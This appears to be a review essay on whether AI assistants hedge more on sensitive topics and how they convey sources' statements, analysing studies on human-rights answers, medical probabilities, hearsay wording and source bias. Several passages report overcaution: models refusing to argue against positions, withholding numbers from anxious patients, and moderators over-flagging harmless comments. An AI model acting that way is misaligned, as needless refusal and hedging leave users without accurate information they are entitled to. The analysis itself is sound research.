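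In *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news*, Clelland and Haigh (2023) used a fully crossed design in which 200 participants played a medical specialist and wrote a letter in their own words. The diagnosis was either certain or uncertain, and the letter went to either the patient or the patient's family doctor. Contrary to the prediction, participants hedged no more to patients than to doctors, but their letters to patients were longer and had more phrases like "unfortunately". Perhaps people who choose from a list can show tact only by changing the probability, while letter writers can show it elsewhere in the letter. A crossed test of assistants should therefore let them write freely, as they do for their users.

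Other studies of models cover only half of the design. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) compared how often four models mistook real entertainment news and real hard news for fake. Two of them made the mistake more often with entertainment news. But using only real articles doesn't hold a model's uncertainty constant, because a story about a celebrity's private life may be harder to check. The models also gave verdicts rather than hedged answers.

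### Adapting the test to attribution

To test "said" and "claimed", researchers can keep the evidence fixed and change the source. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, did this with 4,800 short texts on social and political subjects. Four models rated their agreement with each text, with no source and under nine different attributions. All four agreed less when the stated author was "a person from China".

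Agreement doesn't measure doubt, however. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with one text in favour of Taiwan's independence fell from 85 percent to 0 when the stated author changed from "a person" to "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese author should be expected to support the One-China principle, which has no bearing on whether the text is right.

A test of attribution needs two scores. The report score measures how firmly the writer vouches that somebody made the statement, with 1 meaning fully. The content score measures the writer's stance on the statement itself, from −1 (rejects it) through 0 (leaves it open) to 1 (vouches for it). The scores in the table below are illustrative.

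| Sentence | Report | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Forty people died. | No report mentioned | 1 |
| The ministry said forty people died. | 1 | 0 |
| The ministry claimed forty people died. | 1 | Slightly below 0 |
| The ministry reportedly said forty people died. | Below 1 | 0 |
| Forty people reportedly died. | 1, but the source is unnamed | 0 or slightly below |
| The ministry said forty people died, and hospital records confirm it. | 1 | 1 |

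Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, shows how much the separation can matter. Three AI agents planned a trip, and one of them had the wrong destination. When the agents could read each other's messages, the error score rose by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1 if every mention of a wrong fact counted. If only facts that an agent asserted as its own counted, the change was −0.02, which could be chance. The agents had mostly been reporting their teammate's mistake, not repeating it. (Language models assigned the labels, and no person had checked them.)

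Human checks are important here because models have been poor at tracking sources. In *Zero-Shot Belief* (Murzaku and Rambow, 2025), the top score was 79 out of 100 for labelling writers' commitments but only 25 for labelling those of quoted sources, partly because models confused the source with the writer. Those models are now old, but a newer model used as a judge would need to pass the same kind of check.

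An assistant could summarise an invented file containing a government's casualty figure and some hospital records. Researchers would vary whether the records confirm the figure and which side of the war the government is on. The report score should stay at 1 throughout, because the file always contains the government's statement. The content score should follow the records. If it changes with the government's side while the records stay the same, the assistant's wording depends on the source's identity.

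A source's track record is evidence, though, so it would be reasonable to doubt a ministry more if it often gives false figures. The file should therefore show both governments as equally accurate in the past, or include independent records strong enough to establish the correct number.

### Objections

People will disagree about which topics are sensitive. A border dispute may be very sensitive in two countries and unknown elsewhere. Researchers can recruit raters from several countries, use the average rating instead of a yes-or-no label, and check whether the result depends on whose ratings they use. But close agreement doesn't guarantee good ratings. Sadi and colleagues' two raters agreed on 92.5 percent of the answers they both marked for correctness, yet both had been marking requests for clarification as wrong answers, so the researchers had to change 247 labels.

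An open criminal case can justify "alleged" however strong the evidence is. If most of the sensitive statements concern open cases, ordinary legal caution will appear in the regression as an effect of sensitivity. The test should therefore include the stage of the case as a separate variable, which can be distinguished from sensitivity because a crime can still be upsetting to discuss after the verdict.

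Hedges about values aren't factual errors either. In *Hedging and Non-Affirmation*, Javed, Yanni and colleagues (2026) asked seven models whether members of 205 national and ethnic groups should have various human rights. They counted an answer as hedged if it raised an opposing view without strongly refuting it. They can fairly object if a model affirms a right for one group and hedges about the same right for another. But the expected "yes" comes from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, not from factual evidence, so the result can't show whether hedging depends on factual uncertainty. A crossed test should score only the factual sentences in an answer and analyse the value judgements separately, as Cheon did.

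The hardest objection is that some topics deserve more caution at the same level of confidence. A 5 percent chance of error matters more for a drug dose than for a restaurant's opening hours, so a positive c isn't always a fault. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues leave open how to distinguish poor calibration from socially appropriate hedging. Still, a reader can't tell whether "may" reflects how likely an error is or how serious it would be. An assistant can convey the seriousness by adding "Check this dose with a pharmacist," which doesn't make a well-established dose sound doubtful.

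## Do assistants hedge more when a topic is sensitive?

Assistants sometimes appear to hedge more when a topic is sensitive. Researchers have found that assistants added opposing views, left out numbers or treated true reports as doubtful when the subject or the user's tone changed. But none of these studies used the full crossed design, so each result could have another explanation.

### Human rights for 205 groups

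Javed and colleagues put 23 yes-or-no questions about civil and political rights to seven models. They asked each question about people from 194 countries and about 11 groups without a state of their own, such as Kurds and Uyghurs. A typical question was whether people from a certain country should have the right to own property. Each model gave one answer per question and group, 4,738 in all. (That is 23 × 206, and the paper does once put the number of groups at 206, so the calculations below use 206.)

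Since "hedging" in this study means raising an opposing view without strongly refuting it, "Yes, although the government disagrees" counts as a hedge, and "yes, probably" doesn't. An answer counts even if it plays the opposing view down or only alludes to it, but not if it only describes how well the law protects the right in practice. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini judged each answer, and both had to find a hedge. (GPT-4.1 Mini was also one of the seven models tested, so it helped to judge its own answers.)

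One pair of answers shows what the researchers were worried about. Asked whether members of a persecuted minority should have the right to return to their country, a model said yes and cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. When the question was about people from a particular nation, it called the matter complex and included a section of arguments against, among them national security. (The paper hides both names.)

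The table shows the percentage of groups for which a model hedged at least once across 23 questions. The researchers also tried two rewordings, one that began "Given their history" and one that asked whether the group should be denied the right.

| Model | Plain question | "Given their history" | "Should they be denied" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28.6 | 52.9 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7 | 22.8 | 21.8 |
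| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 24.8 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.9 | 14.6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 3.4 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | 21.3 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4 | 10.7 | 1.9 |

Hedging was rarer than "at least once in 23" suggests. The paper's list of the groups each model hedged about most implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged in between 90 and 139 of its 4,738 answers, or 2 to 3 percent. GPT-4.1 hedged in about 25, or half a percent.

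On average, models hedged most about the right to take part in elections. Property, protest and displacement also ranked high, while no model hedged about slavery or torture. This looks like sensitivity, since governments openly dispute who may vote or protest and hardly any will defend slavery, but some of the questions are also less clear than others. Whether people should be free from slavery doesn't depend on which country they are in. "Should people from Australia have the right to take part in elections?" could be about elections in Australia or in a country they have moved to, and the second is a real policy dispute.

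### Is the group the strongest influence?

Javed and colleagues report that hedging depended significantly on the group in four of the seven models. They also conclude that the group's identity predicts hedging and failure to say yes better than any other factor they tested, including the right in question, the level of conflict in the country, whether the group has a state, and national income.

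They base the comparison on Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of categories are associated, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). It comes from the chi-square statistic, χ², which grows as the observed counts move away from what independence would predict. When the outcome is simply "hedged" or "not hedged",

V = √(χ² ÷ number of answers)

V is above zero even when there is no association, because hedges spread at random would still fall on some groups more than others. χ² would then average about one less than the number of groups, so with 206 groups and 4,738 answers, chance alone gives a V of about √(205 ÷ 4,738), or 0.21. With 23 questions, it gives about √(22 ÷ 4,738), or 0.07, and with four levels of conflict about 0.03.

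So a raw V of 0.2 for identity is what pure noise would produce, whereas the same value for the right asked about would be a substantial effect. GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash both have a V of 0.205 for identity, and in both cases the hedges are spread slightly *more* evenly over the groups than chance would lead one to expect. (The paper prints p-values just above 0.05 for these two, as if they had narrowly missed significance. With a χ² below the chance average, the p-values should be above 0.5.)

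A common correction subtracts the part due to chance before taking the square root:

corrected V = √(χ² ÷ n − (k − 1) ÷ (n − 1))

Here n is the number of answers and k is the number of categories, and a negative result counts as zero. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, χ² for identity is 452.9, so the first term is 0.096. Subtracting 0.043 for chance leaves 0.052, which gives a corrected V of 0.23. For GPT-4.1, χ² is 249.2, so the first term is 0.053. The remainder is 0.009, which gives a corrected V of 0.10.

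| Model | Identity, raw | Identity, corrected | Right asked about, raw | Right asked about, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.21 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

(For Claude Sonnet 4, the paper's χ² and V don't agree. The table uses V, which fits the paper's list of hedged groups.)

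In the raw figures, all six models hedge more on identity than on the right. After the correction, three of them hedge more on the right, and only Gemini 2.5 Pro hedges clearly more on identity with a solid number of hedges to support the difference.

The two Claude results rest on very few hedges. Claude Opus 4.1 hedged nine times, twice about Israel and once each about seven other groups. Claude Sonnet 4 hedged six times, twice about Palestine. If hedges were spread across groups at random, at least two would fall on the same group about 15 percent of the time with nine hedges and about 7 percent of the time with six. By a similar calculation, a spread as uneven as GPT-4.1's would occur by chance about 5 to 7 percent of the time. The paper gives smaller p-values for all three models because the chi-square test assumes several expected hedges per group, and here the expected number was a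 small fraction of one.

Group identity was also bound to have a χ² at least as high as that of conflict level or statelessness, whatever the models did. Conflict level and statelessness are properties of the group, so sorting answers by group also sorts them by these two properties, and dividing the same answers more finely can't lower χ².

In the remaining model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the effect is real and fairly large. It hedged on 6 of the 23 questions each for Cuba and Singapore, 5 each for Sahrawis and Palestine, and 4 each for Catalans and Kashmiris. Most of these names seem politically sensitive, either because people dispute who should govern a territory or because a government restricts political rights and defends doing so. The model may have been repeating arguments that appeared with each name in its training data.

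Nobody measured Gemini's uncertainty, though, or rated how sensitive each group was. Hedges about what people should be allowed to do also don't express doubt about facts.

Adding "Given their history" raised the share of groups that Gemini 2.5 Flash hedged about from 3 percent to 21 percent. This jump has a simpler explanation. The phrase prompts the model to discuss history and implies that history might be a reason to refuse the right, so a model that mentioned past disputes was more or less doing what the user asked.

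### Arguing for and against the same thing

Comparing two sides of one topic avoids some of these problems, because the topic is equally sensitive on both sides. For *Clash of Languages*, researchers had 11 models write passages on 14 social and political topics in 16 languages. For every combination, each model argued for a position, argued against it, and wrote neutrally. A judge model then scored a sample of the arguments for hedging:

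| Score | What the passage looks like |
|---|---|
| 1 | A direct argument with no caveats |
| 2 | One minor caveat |
| 3 | Several caveats, but a clear position |
| 4 | So many caveats that the argument is much weaker |
| 5 | Hardly any position left |

Across about 12,300 pairs, passages arguing against a position scored 0.43 points higher than passages arguing for it. All 11 models showed the gap, from 0.11 for Gemini 3 Flash (which was also the judge) to 0.88 for Aya Expanse 32B. The gap also appeared in all 16 languages. It was well above average in English and German, and among the smallest in Swahili and Japanese. The models also refused to argue against positions nearly three times as often as they refused to argue for them.

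This gap could reflect a bias in the models against some conclusions, but the two sides were often not equally reasonable. For example, a model could be asked for a news article on the cost of healthcare that opposed "medical services". For education it had to oppose "school systems", and for public transport "urban mobility". Hardly anybody holds these views, and a sensible human writer would add caveats too. On climate change, arguing against "environmental policies" may also tempt a writer to make claims with weak evidence. The gap could therefore come from the strength of the case, the model's training, or the oddness of the request.

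The same judge compared how helpful the models were to each side. It rated them even-handed in 85.5 percent of pairs overall, but in only 60 to 75 percent on gender, immigration and climate change. They scored above 82 percent on the other eleven topics, which included crime, religion and nationalism. This suggests that political sensitivity alone doesn't cause uneven treatment, since religion and nationalism are sensitive too. Another judge, from OpenAI, rated 97 percent of a smaller sample even-handed. The judges agreed about which topics were worst, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the percentages.

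One cautious answer about immigration is poor evidence that an assistant is generally cautious about immigration. The researchers located each neutral passage on a line between the model's own arguments for and against. Differences among passages by the same model in the same language on the same topic made up 88 percent of all the variation. These differences stayed about as large when the researchers removed the randomness from the models' word choice, and most of them apparently came from how the researchers had phrased the request. Only the remaining 12 percent of the variation followed a pattern. Of that part, 62 percent came from the language of the request and 12 percent from the choice of model.

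### Serious illnesses and anxious patients

Researchers can make a cleaner comparison in medicine, because they can keep a probability word the same and change the illness. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, 2025) asked four chatbots to interpret ten terms, such as "rare" and "likely", in simulated questions from patients. They varied how severe the condition was and whether the patient sounded anxious, and counted how often the chatbots gave no number.

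| Chatbot | Mild condition | Severe condition | Calm patient | Anxious patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 88.8% | 98.2% | 88.5% | 98.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 90.8% | 95.2% | 91.8% | 94.2% |
| Grok 2.0 | 65.7% | 86.5% | 61.2% | 91.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.3% | 38.5% | 19.0% | 42.8% |

(The "mild" and "calm" columns follow from the published overall rates, on the assumption that half of each chatbot's 800 questions were severe and half anxious, which fits the published margins of error.)

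Overall, the odds that a chatbot answered without a number were 3.25 times as high when the condition was severe and 4.63 times as high when the wording was anxious. The chatbots date from early 2025 and are well behind current ones, but the design comes closer to isolating sensitivity than any other here.

A chatbot might still have been less sure what a doctor meant by "rare" when the question was about a grave illness, because the word has no fixed value in everyday use and people read "possible" as more probable when a condition is more serious. When the researchers made the chatbots always give a number, most of the numbers shifted with severity or anxiety. They were also far from official usage. European labelling guidance reserves "common" for side effects in 1 to 10 percent of patients, while the chatbots' averages ranged from 16.5 to 65.5 percent. Some reluctance to name a figure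 was justified, even if this inaccuracy wasn't the reason for it.

Anxiety is harder to explain that way. "Rare" means the same thing whether a patient is frightened or calm, and a patient's fear isn't evidence of how often the condition occurs. The best alternative explanation is that the chatbots responded as if anxious patients were asking for comfort, not a statistic. Their answers to anxious patients were 69 percent longer and slightly easier to read, which fits this explanation. Still, leaving out the number isn't obviously kind. Jackson and colleagues point out that patients generally prefer to get one, and someone already worried may imagine something much worse than the truth.

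These chatbots left out numbers, which is different from choosing weaker words. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues found that the stakes had no consistent effect when models only had to match phrases to given probabilities. Some of the smaller models varied between settings, but less so when the researchers also stated the key statistics in the prompt. Sensitivity may affect answers most when the model has to estimate the probability itself and choose whether to mention it.

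### "Just tell me"

*Demands Are All You Need* (2026), a small student experiment, tested how much users can reduce an assistant's hedging by asking. It put 100 questions to GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Half were factual, such as who wrote *Hamlet*, and half were matters of opinion, such as whether remote work is better than office work. Each question had a mild version that welcomed caveats, a plain version, and a forceful version that demanded a straight answer with "no maybes, no qualifiers". GPT-4o mini then scored all 900 answers from 0 (no hedging) to 4 (almost nothing but hedging).

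| | Mild | Plain | Forceful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Opinion questions | 2.38 | 1.59 | 0.43 |

The main result is the drop on opinion questions from 2.38 with the mild version to 0.43 with the forceful one. But the mild version asked for caveats and the forceful one banned them, so the drop may show little more than that the models follow instructions. Comparing the plain version, at 1.59, with the forceful one is fairer because the plain version neither asked for caveats nor banned them, though the forceful version's ban still affects the comparison.

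The ban on hedging worked well even though the question about remote work was the same each time and "just tell me" added no information about it. A user's tone alone can therefore remove hedges, so their absence in a reply to a demanding user doesn't show that the matter is settled. When told to give no qualifiers on whether eating meat is ethical, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no, then added that its straight answer had been misleading because ethics doesn't work that way.

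The gap in hedging between factual and opinion questions (0.07 against 1.59 in the plain version) doesn't measure the effect of sensitivity, because the factual questions were very easy and some of the opinion questions, such as the best programming language for beginners, weren't sensitive. A fairer comparison would use hard factual questions on both sensitive and non-sensitive subjects. The distinction between fact and opinion was also unclear. All three models scored 3 for hedging on the mild version of "How many continents are there?", which is reasonable because the number depends on the convention a country teaches.

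### Doubt about gossip and harmless remarks

AI models do not always express more doubt about sensitive topics. Two of the four models that Lai tested wrongly labeled entertainment news as fake more often than hard news, such as stories about crime and politics. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5 percent of real entertainment stories fake, compared with 7.4 percent of real hard news. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 20.9 and 12.1 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such mistakes and showed no clear difference between the two categories.

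The breathless style of celebrity news doesn't seem to be the main cause. Lai had 50 of the entertainment stories rewritten as sober news reports, and GPT-5.2 then called 32 percent of them fake, up from 22 percent. DeepSeek's rate stayed at 10 percent. In a sample of 85 mistaken verdicts, about a third of the models' stated reasons described claims about private life as impossible to verify, and a quarter expressed distrust of entertainment journalism in general.

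Both reasons have something to them. Private life is harder to check, and gossip sites do print many false stories, so a model with only the text to go on might reasonably start with more suspicion. Lai's test included only true stories, so it counts the cost of that suspicion and not its benefit. But telling DeepSeek to act as an entertainment fact-checker reversed about half of its mistakes, without making it noticeably worse at spotting fake stories. At least some of its suspicion was therefore doing no useful work. (The verdicts were also unstable. When Lai repeated the original test on DeepSeek's 249 mistakes, 94 of them changed to "real".)

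In older models that moderated online comments, a topic could affect the model's judgement even when the comment never mentioned it. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged "Yes you are." as toxic. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected short, harmless comments like this and asked the models to imagine who had written each one and why. The imagined scenes leaned more towards debates, conspiracies and politics for comments a model had wrongly flagged than for comments it had correctly passed. Putting a topic in front of a comment also changed how often the models flagged it.

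This evidence is about moderation, not hedging, and the models may have made up the imagined scenes afterwards. Political arguments online do contain more insults than chats about schools, so the association could be accurate on average and still wrong about "Yes you are." If something similar happens when an assistant answers questions, it could hedge a statement because that statement usually appears alongside doubtful ones.

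### Is caution on charged topics a mistake?

There is a good argument that it isn't. Suppose an assistant has to choose between stating something plainly and hedging it. A plain statement that turns out wrong does harm L, and a hedge on a true statement does harm c, because the reader ignores something useful. Assume for simplicity that a hedged error does no harm. If q is the chance that the statement is wrong, hedging is better when

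q × L > (1 − q) × c, which is the same as q > c ÷ (c + L)

If a wrong plain statement is 19 times as harmful as a needless hedge, the assistant should hedge whenever its chance of error is above 5 percent. If the two are equally harmful, it should hedge only above 50 percent. So if the first case describes a drug interaction and the second a film's release date, an assistant with a 10 percent chance of error on each should hedge only about the drug interaction.

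The calculation works, but it assumes that a needless hedge does little harm, which is often false on charged topics. A parent who reads that a vaccine "may be" safe can decide to skip it, and a court that reads that a massacre "reportedly" happened can give too much weight to a denial. Sensitivity tends to raise both L and c, and whether to hedge depends on their ratio, so a topic can be extremely sensitive without justifying any extra hedging.

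When an assistant hedges because a mistake would be harmful, readers can also end up counting the stakes twice. Suppose a nurse will give a dose only if it is at least 90 percent certain to be right, because a mistake could harm the patient. The assistant is 95 percent sure but writes "may" for the same reason. The nurse takes "may" to mean about 60 percent and doesn't give the dose. If the assistant had told her how sure it was, she would have given it, and been right to. She knows her situation better than the assistant does, so it should report the probability and let her weigh the risk.

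A second argument for caution is that one assistant talks to a vast number of people. If it took sides on abortion, it would push them all in the same direction, whereas a columnist who does so is one voice among many. Developers' rules on neutrality often reflect this concern. It seems to me a strong reason for an assistant to withhold its opinion on abortion, but not to sound unsure about how many abortions took place last year. Javed and colleagues similarly accept hedging where several views are justifiable, but object to it where the Universal Declaration has already settled the question.

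The third argument, which is harder to answer, is that a model may have learned more falsehoods about wars and elections than about the tides, because people spread more of them. It may repeat the same falsehood every time it is asked, in which case its intrinsic confidence would be high and its accuracy low. A developer might sensibly respond by making the assistant more cautious about all such topics. But controversy also leads to historical research, court cases and large clinical trials, so some of the most bitterly disputed facts are among the best documented. A rule based only on how controversial a topic is would make the assistant hedge on those facts as well as on rumours. If the concern is bad sources, the assistant should assess the sources for each claim instead.

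So there are often good reasons to be careful, but most of them aren't doubts about the facts, and "may" and "reportedly" are the wrong words for them. The alternatives aren't difficult to write (the conflict in the third row is invented):

| Reason for care | Wording that suggests factual doubt | Wording that gives the reason |
|---|---|---|
| People's values differ | The death penalty may be wrong. | People disagree about the death penalty, partly because they disagree about what punishment is for. |
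| A mistake would be dangerous | Four grams of paracetamol a day may be the limit for adults. | The usual limit for a healthy adult is four grams a day. Going over it can destroy the liver, so check the labels of any other medicines. |
| One side denies it | The army reportedly shelled the village. | UN investigators found that the army shelled the village. The army denies it. |
| The evidence is weak | The army shelled the village. | The army may have shelled the village. Nobody has been able to get there to check. |

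This kind of wording can also cause problems. "People disagree about whether vaccines cause autism" is true but badly misleading, because it omits that the people who have studied the question overwhelmingly agree that they don't. A writer who reports a disagreement has to say who is on each side and what they disagree about. Safety warnings become less effective if every answer includes one. An assistant that explains each reason for caution will also write longer answers, which make readers more confident whether or not the answers are right.

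Models can already, at least partly, discuss the politics of a human right openly without casting doubt on the right itself. Among the human-rights answers that seemed to offer more than one perspective but didn't count as hedging, about two thirds gave facts about how far a country protects the right in law or in practice. Such an answer might be "yes, and the government there doesn't allow it."

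## Do assistants pass on a source's statement with the right amount of doubt?

Much of what an assistant writes about current events is second-hand. It reads somebody's statement in a document, relies on it to some extent, and retells it. *SUMREN* (Gangi Reddy, Elfardy and colleagues, 2022) had people mark the reported statements in 633 news articles about major events, and these made up 45 percent of the text. An assistant that handles attribution badly could therefore distort nearly half of such an article. It could give a statement the wrong weight when reading it, or read it correctly and then leave out the source when retelling it.

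### "You learned" and "someone said"

*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) provides the cleanest test of reading. Each item started with a photograph's caption and a statement that might be true of the scene. The model gave the probability that the statement was true, and in separate calls gave it again after an extra sentence that made the statement more or less likely. In an invented example, the caption describes a man cycling down a hill, the statement is that he is in a race, and the extra sentence is that he has a number pinned to his back. Only the introduction to the extra sentence varied, and it was either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

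Jhang tested 15 configurations, each a combination of a model, its settings and the way it was called. With the "you learned" wording, the probability moved in the expected direction by 16 to 29 percentage points on average. With "someone said", it moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of the 15 configurations. The wording made no clear difference in the other two, gpt-oss-120b and the small Qwen3.5-4B.

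How much trust does that amount to? Suppose a model treats the anonymous speaker as right with probability r, and otherwise ignores the sentence. Then

movement after "someone said" = r × movement after "you learned"

The last column of the table gives r for the seven configurations with separate results for supporting and opposing sentences.

| Model | Supporting sentence | Opposing sentence | r |
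|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.9 → 23.3 | 24.7 → 16.5 | 0.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 25.4 → 24.0 | 18.6 → 13.9 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 27.9 → 24.9 | 28.7 → 23.5 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.9 → 25.5 | 26.4 → 19.6 | 0.85 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.8 → 16.1 | 17.3 → 17.2 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.9 → 15.0 | 21.3 → 18.3 | 0.90 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 14.4 → 4.7 | 25.6 → 25.7 | 0.76 |

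(Each cell shows the average movement in points with "you learned" and then with "someone said".)

Most of these models gave an unnamed speaker's statement about 80 to 90 percent of the weight of established fact. That is reasonable for a bystander describing what they can see, but high for a rumour. Jhang does not claim to know how much less weight such statements should get, because the data show only whether each sentence should raise or lower the probability.

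The discount also differed between supporting and opposing sentences, which r alone can't explain because it would reduce both effects by the same share. In GPT-6.1 Sol, supporting hearsay lost about a tenth of its effect, and opposing hearsay lost a third. Claude and Gemini tended the same way. In OLMo 2 the pattern was reversed, with supporting hearsay having little effect and opposing hearsay keeping its full effect. Perhaps opposing sentences clash more often with the obvious reading of the caption, which makes the stronger models more likely to treat the speaker as mistaken. Jhang noticed the split only after seeing the results and didn't test it.

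Some updates also went the wrong way. Changing "you learned" to "someone said" raised the number from 22 to 28 of 240 for GPT-6.1 Sol and from 78 to 106 of 480 for OLMo 2. Jhang concludes that hearsay wording changes the direction of some updates as well as their size. This may be true, especially of OLMo 2. But hearsay wording would produce some extra reversals even if it only made updates smaller, because the models gave each probability in a separate call, with some random variation, and random variation reverses small updates more easily than large ones.

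### Reading someone else's "probably"

An assistant that summarises an expert's opinion has to judge how sure the expert is, regardless of its own information about the subject. Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave ten models sentences in which a speaker believes something to be "probable", "highly unlikely" and so on, and asked how likely the speaker thought it was. Seven of the ten gave probabilities similar to people's. However, whether the statement was actually true affected the models' answers substantially more than it affected people's.

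Somebody who thinks it "unlikely" that Canberra is the capital of Australia is as doubtful as somebody who thinks it "unlikely" that Sydney is. A model that assigns different probabilities to the two speakers' beliefs has mixed in its own knowledge. The same mistake in a summary could change a minister's "unlikely" to "possible" because the model's training data contradict the minister's claim. The ten models tested are at least two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current ones.

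### A hearsay ending in Turkish

Turkish shows the choice between a plain statement and "reportedly" more directly, because speakers make it in the verb ending. The past-tense ending *-DI* usually goes with direct evidence or firm commitment, and *-mIş* with hearsay or inference. Karakaş and Şimşek (2026), in *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish*, asked 75 native speakers to finish sentences such as "According to the municipality's SMS alert, the water ..." and "According to the lady next door, the water ...". The information is second-hand in both cases, so if the ending depended only on how the speaker found out, speakers should have used *-mIş* equally often in both.

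Among answers with one of the two endings, people used the hearsay ending 32 percent of the time after a trusted source and 48 percent after an untrusted one. This is compatible with AnderBois's argument that hearsay markers don't encode weak evidence, because speakers can use a marker that means only "I was told" more often when they doubt the source.

Karakaş and Şimşek then gave 200 such sentences to ten models, most of them small and several built for Turkish.

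| | Hearsay ending, trusted source | Hearsay ending, untrusted source |
|---|---|---|
| People | 32% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.5% | 11.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Turkish version | 1.2% | 8.1% |
| Orbita v0.1 | 32.5% | 18.5% |

Like people, Gemma 3 and the Turkish Gemma 2 used the hearsay ending more for untrusted sources, such as a neighbour, than for trusted ones, such as the council. But they still gave about nine in ten of the untrusted statements the plain ending, which presents them as fact. Orbita used the hearsay ending more for the trusted sources. The other models showed no clear difference or gave too few usable answers. None of these models is a leading assistant, and a model that often fails to complete a Turkish sentence may have weak grammar rather than poor judgement of sources.

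### Labels that change the weight of a statement

In English, the source named for a statement clearly affects whether models accept it. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, told 18 open models falsehoods such as "London is the capital of France" in 19 kinds of wording, using about 66,000 sentences. They checked whether each model accepted the falsehood and gave up the true answer. Appeals to an authority ("According to the World Factbook ...") were among the most persuasive wordings, while reports of somebody's belief ("My brother believes ...") and weak hedges like "might be" were among the least.

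A sensible reader would rank these wordings the same way, but the models were also persuaded by commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and by the tone adults use with small children, neither of which provides any evidence. The models had at most 30 billion parameters, and larger ones were persuaded less often, so the leading assistants may be harder to persuade.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, studied which information models select. They showed twelve models pairs of news stories that differed only in the outlet named, and asked which story had the higher journalistic standards. Several models consistently favoured particular outlets. Larger models had stronger preferences, and models with strong preferences largely agreed with each other.

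This result is less damning than it sounds, because a model that has to choose which of two stories with the same content has higher standards can only judge by the outlet's name. Khan and colleagues also found that the preferences adapted to the subject, at least for research papers. One model picked the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 percent of the time for papers on health but only 19 percent for papers on computer vision, which is reasonable for a medical journal.

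Other results are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service in 80 percent of comparisons when it was labeled by name, but in only 53 percent when it was labeled by its X handle. Models also drew different conclusions when given an outlet's founding date instead of its age in years. In tests with real news stories, the models' choices depended largely on the source, and telling them to ignore it mostly failed.

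According to Jhang's review of related work, Schuster and colleagues found that models prefer institutions to individuals and social media when two documents conflict, but that repeating the less credible source's claim several times reverses this preference. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models could barely distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. If these findings hold for search results, a rumour copied across fifty sites could outweigh a single official denial.

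A source label can make a model agree less with text it wrote itself. Germani and Spitale found that the models they tested agreed less with texts attributed to "a person from China". In one of their examples, DeepSeek Reasoner judged its own text on the war in Ukraine, which strongly supported Ukraine's sovereignty. Attributing the text to a person from China changed both the agreement score and the model's reasoning.

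These studies measured choices and agreement, not wording. No published study appears to have counted how often assistants use "said" and "claimed" for different kinds of source, though this would be easy to do. It is therefore an open question whether assistants have picked up journalists' habit of using doubting verbs for the other side's experts.

### When the source disappears

There is better evidence about attribution loss, where "X said that p" becomes "p". Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM (Google's tool for answering questions about documents) on a task like a reporter's background research. They asked each tool five questions about 300 documents on the proposed American ban on TikTok (150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers). The questions ranged from the main arguments for a ban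 to details of particular court cases. Each tool answered them with 10, 100 and all 300 documents, except ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100. This produced 10 answers from ChatGPT and 15 from each of the others. One of the researchers then checked every sentence.

| Tool | Answers with at least one unsupported statement | Average number in those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 4 |
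| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 40% | 1.5 |
| NotebookLM | 13% | 3 |

Of the 40 answers, 12 contained an unsupported statement. Few involved invented names or numbers. More often, the tools described a document's purpose or audience without any basis, or presented an opinion as fact. For example, they turned a senator's view at a hearing into an uncontested statement about the dangers of TikTok, and repeated concerns quoted in a news article as their own assertions. Hedging didn't always help, because the tools sometimes wrote that something "is seen as" a threat without saying who saw it that way.

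Almost half the documents came from a legal dispute, in which each side's filings argue its case. If an assistant repeats a claim from a government brief without "the government argues", it presents one side's argument as fact.

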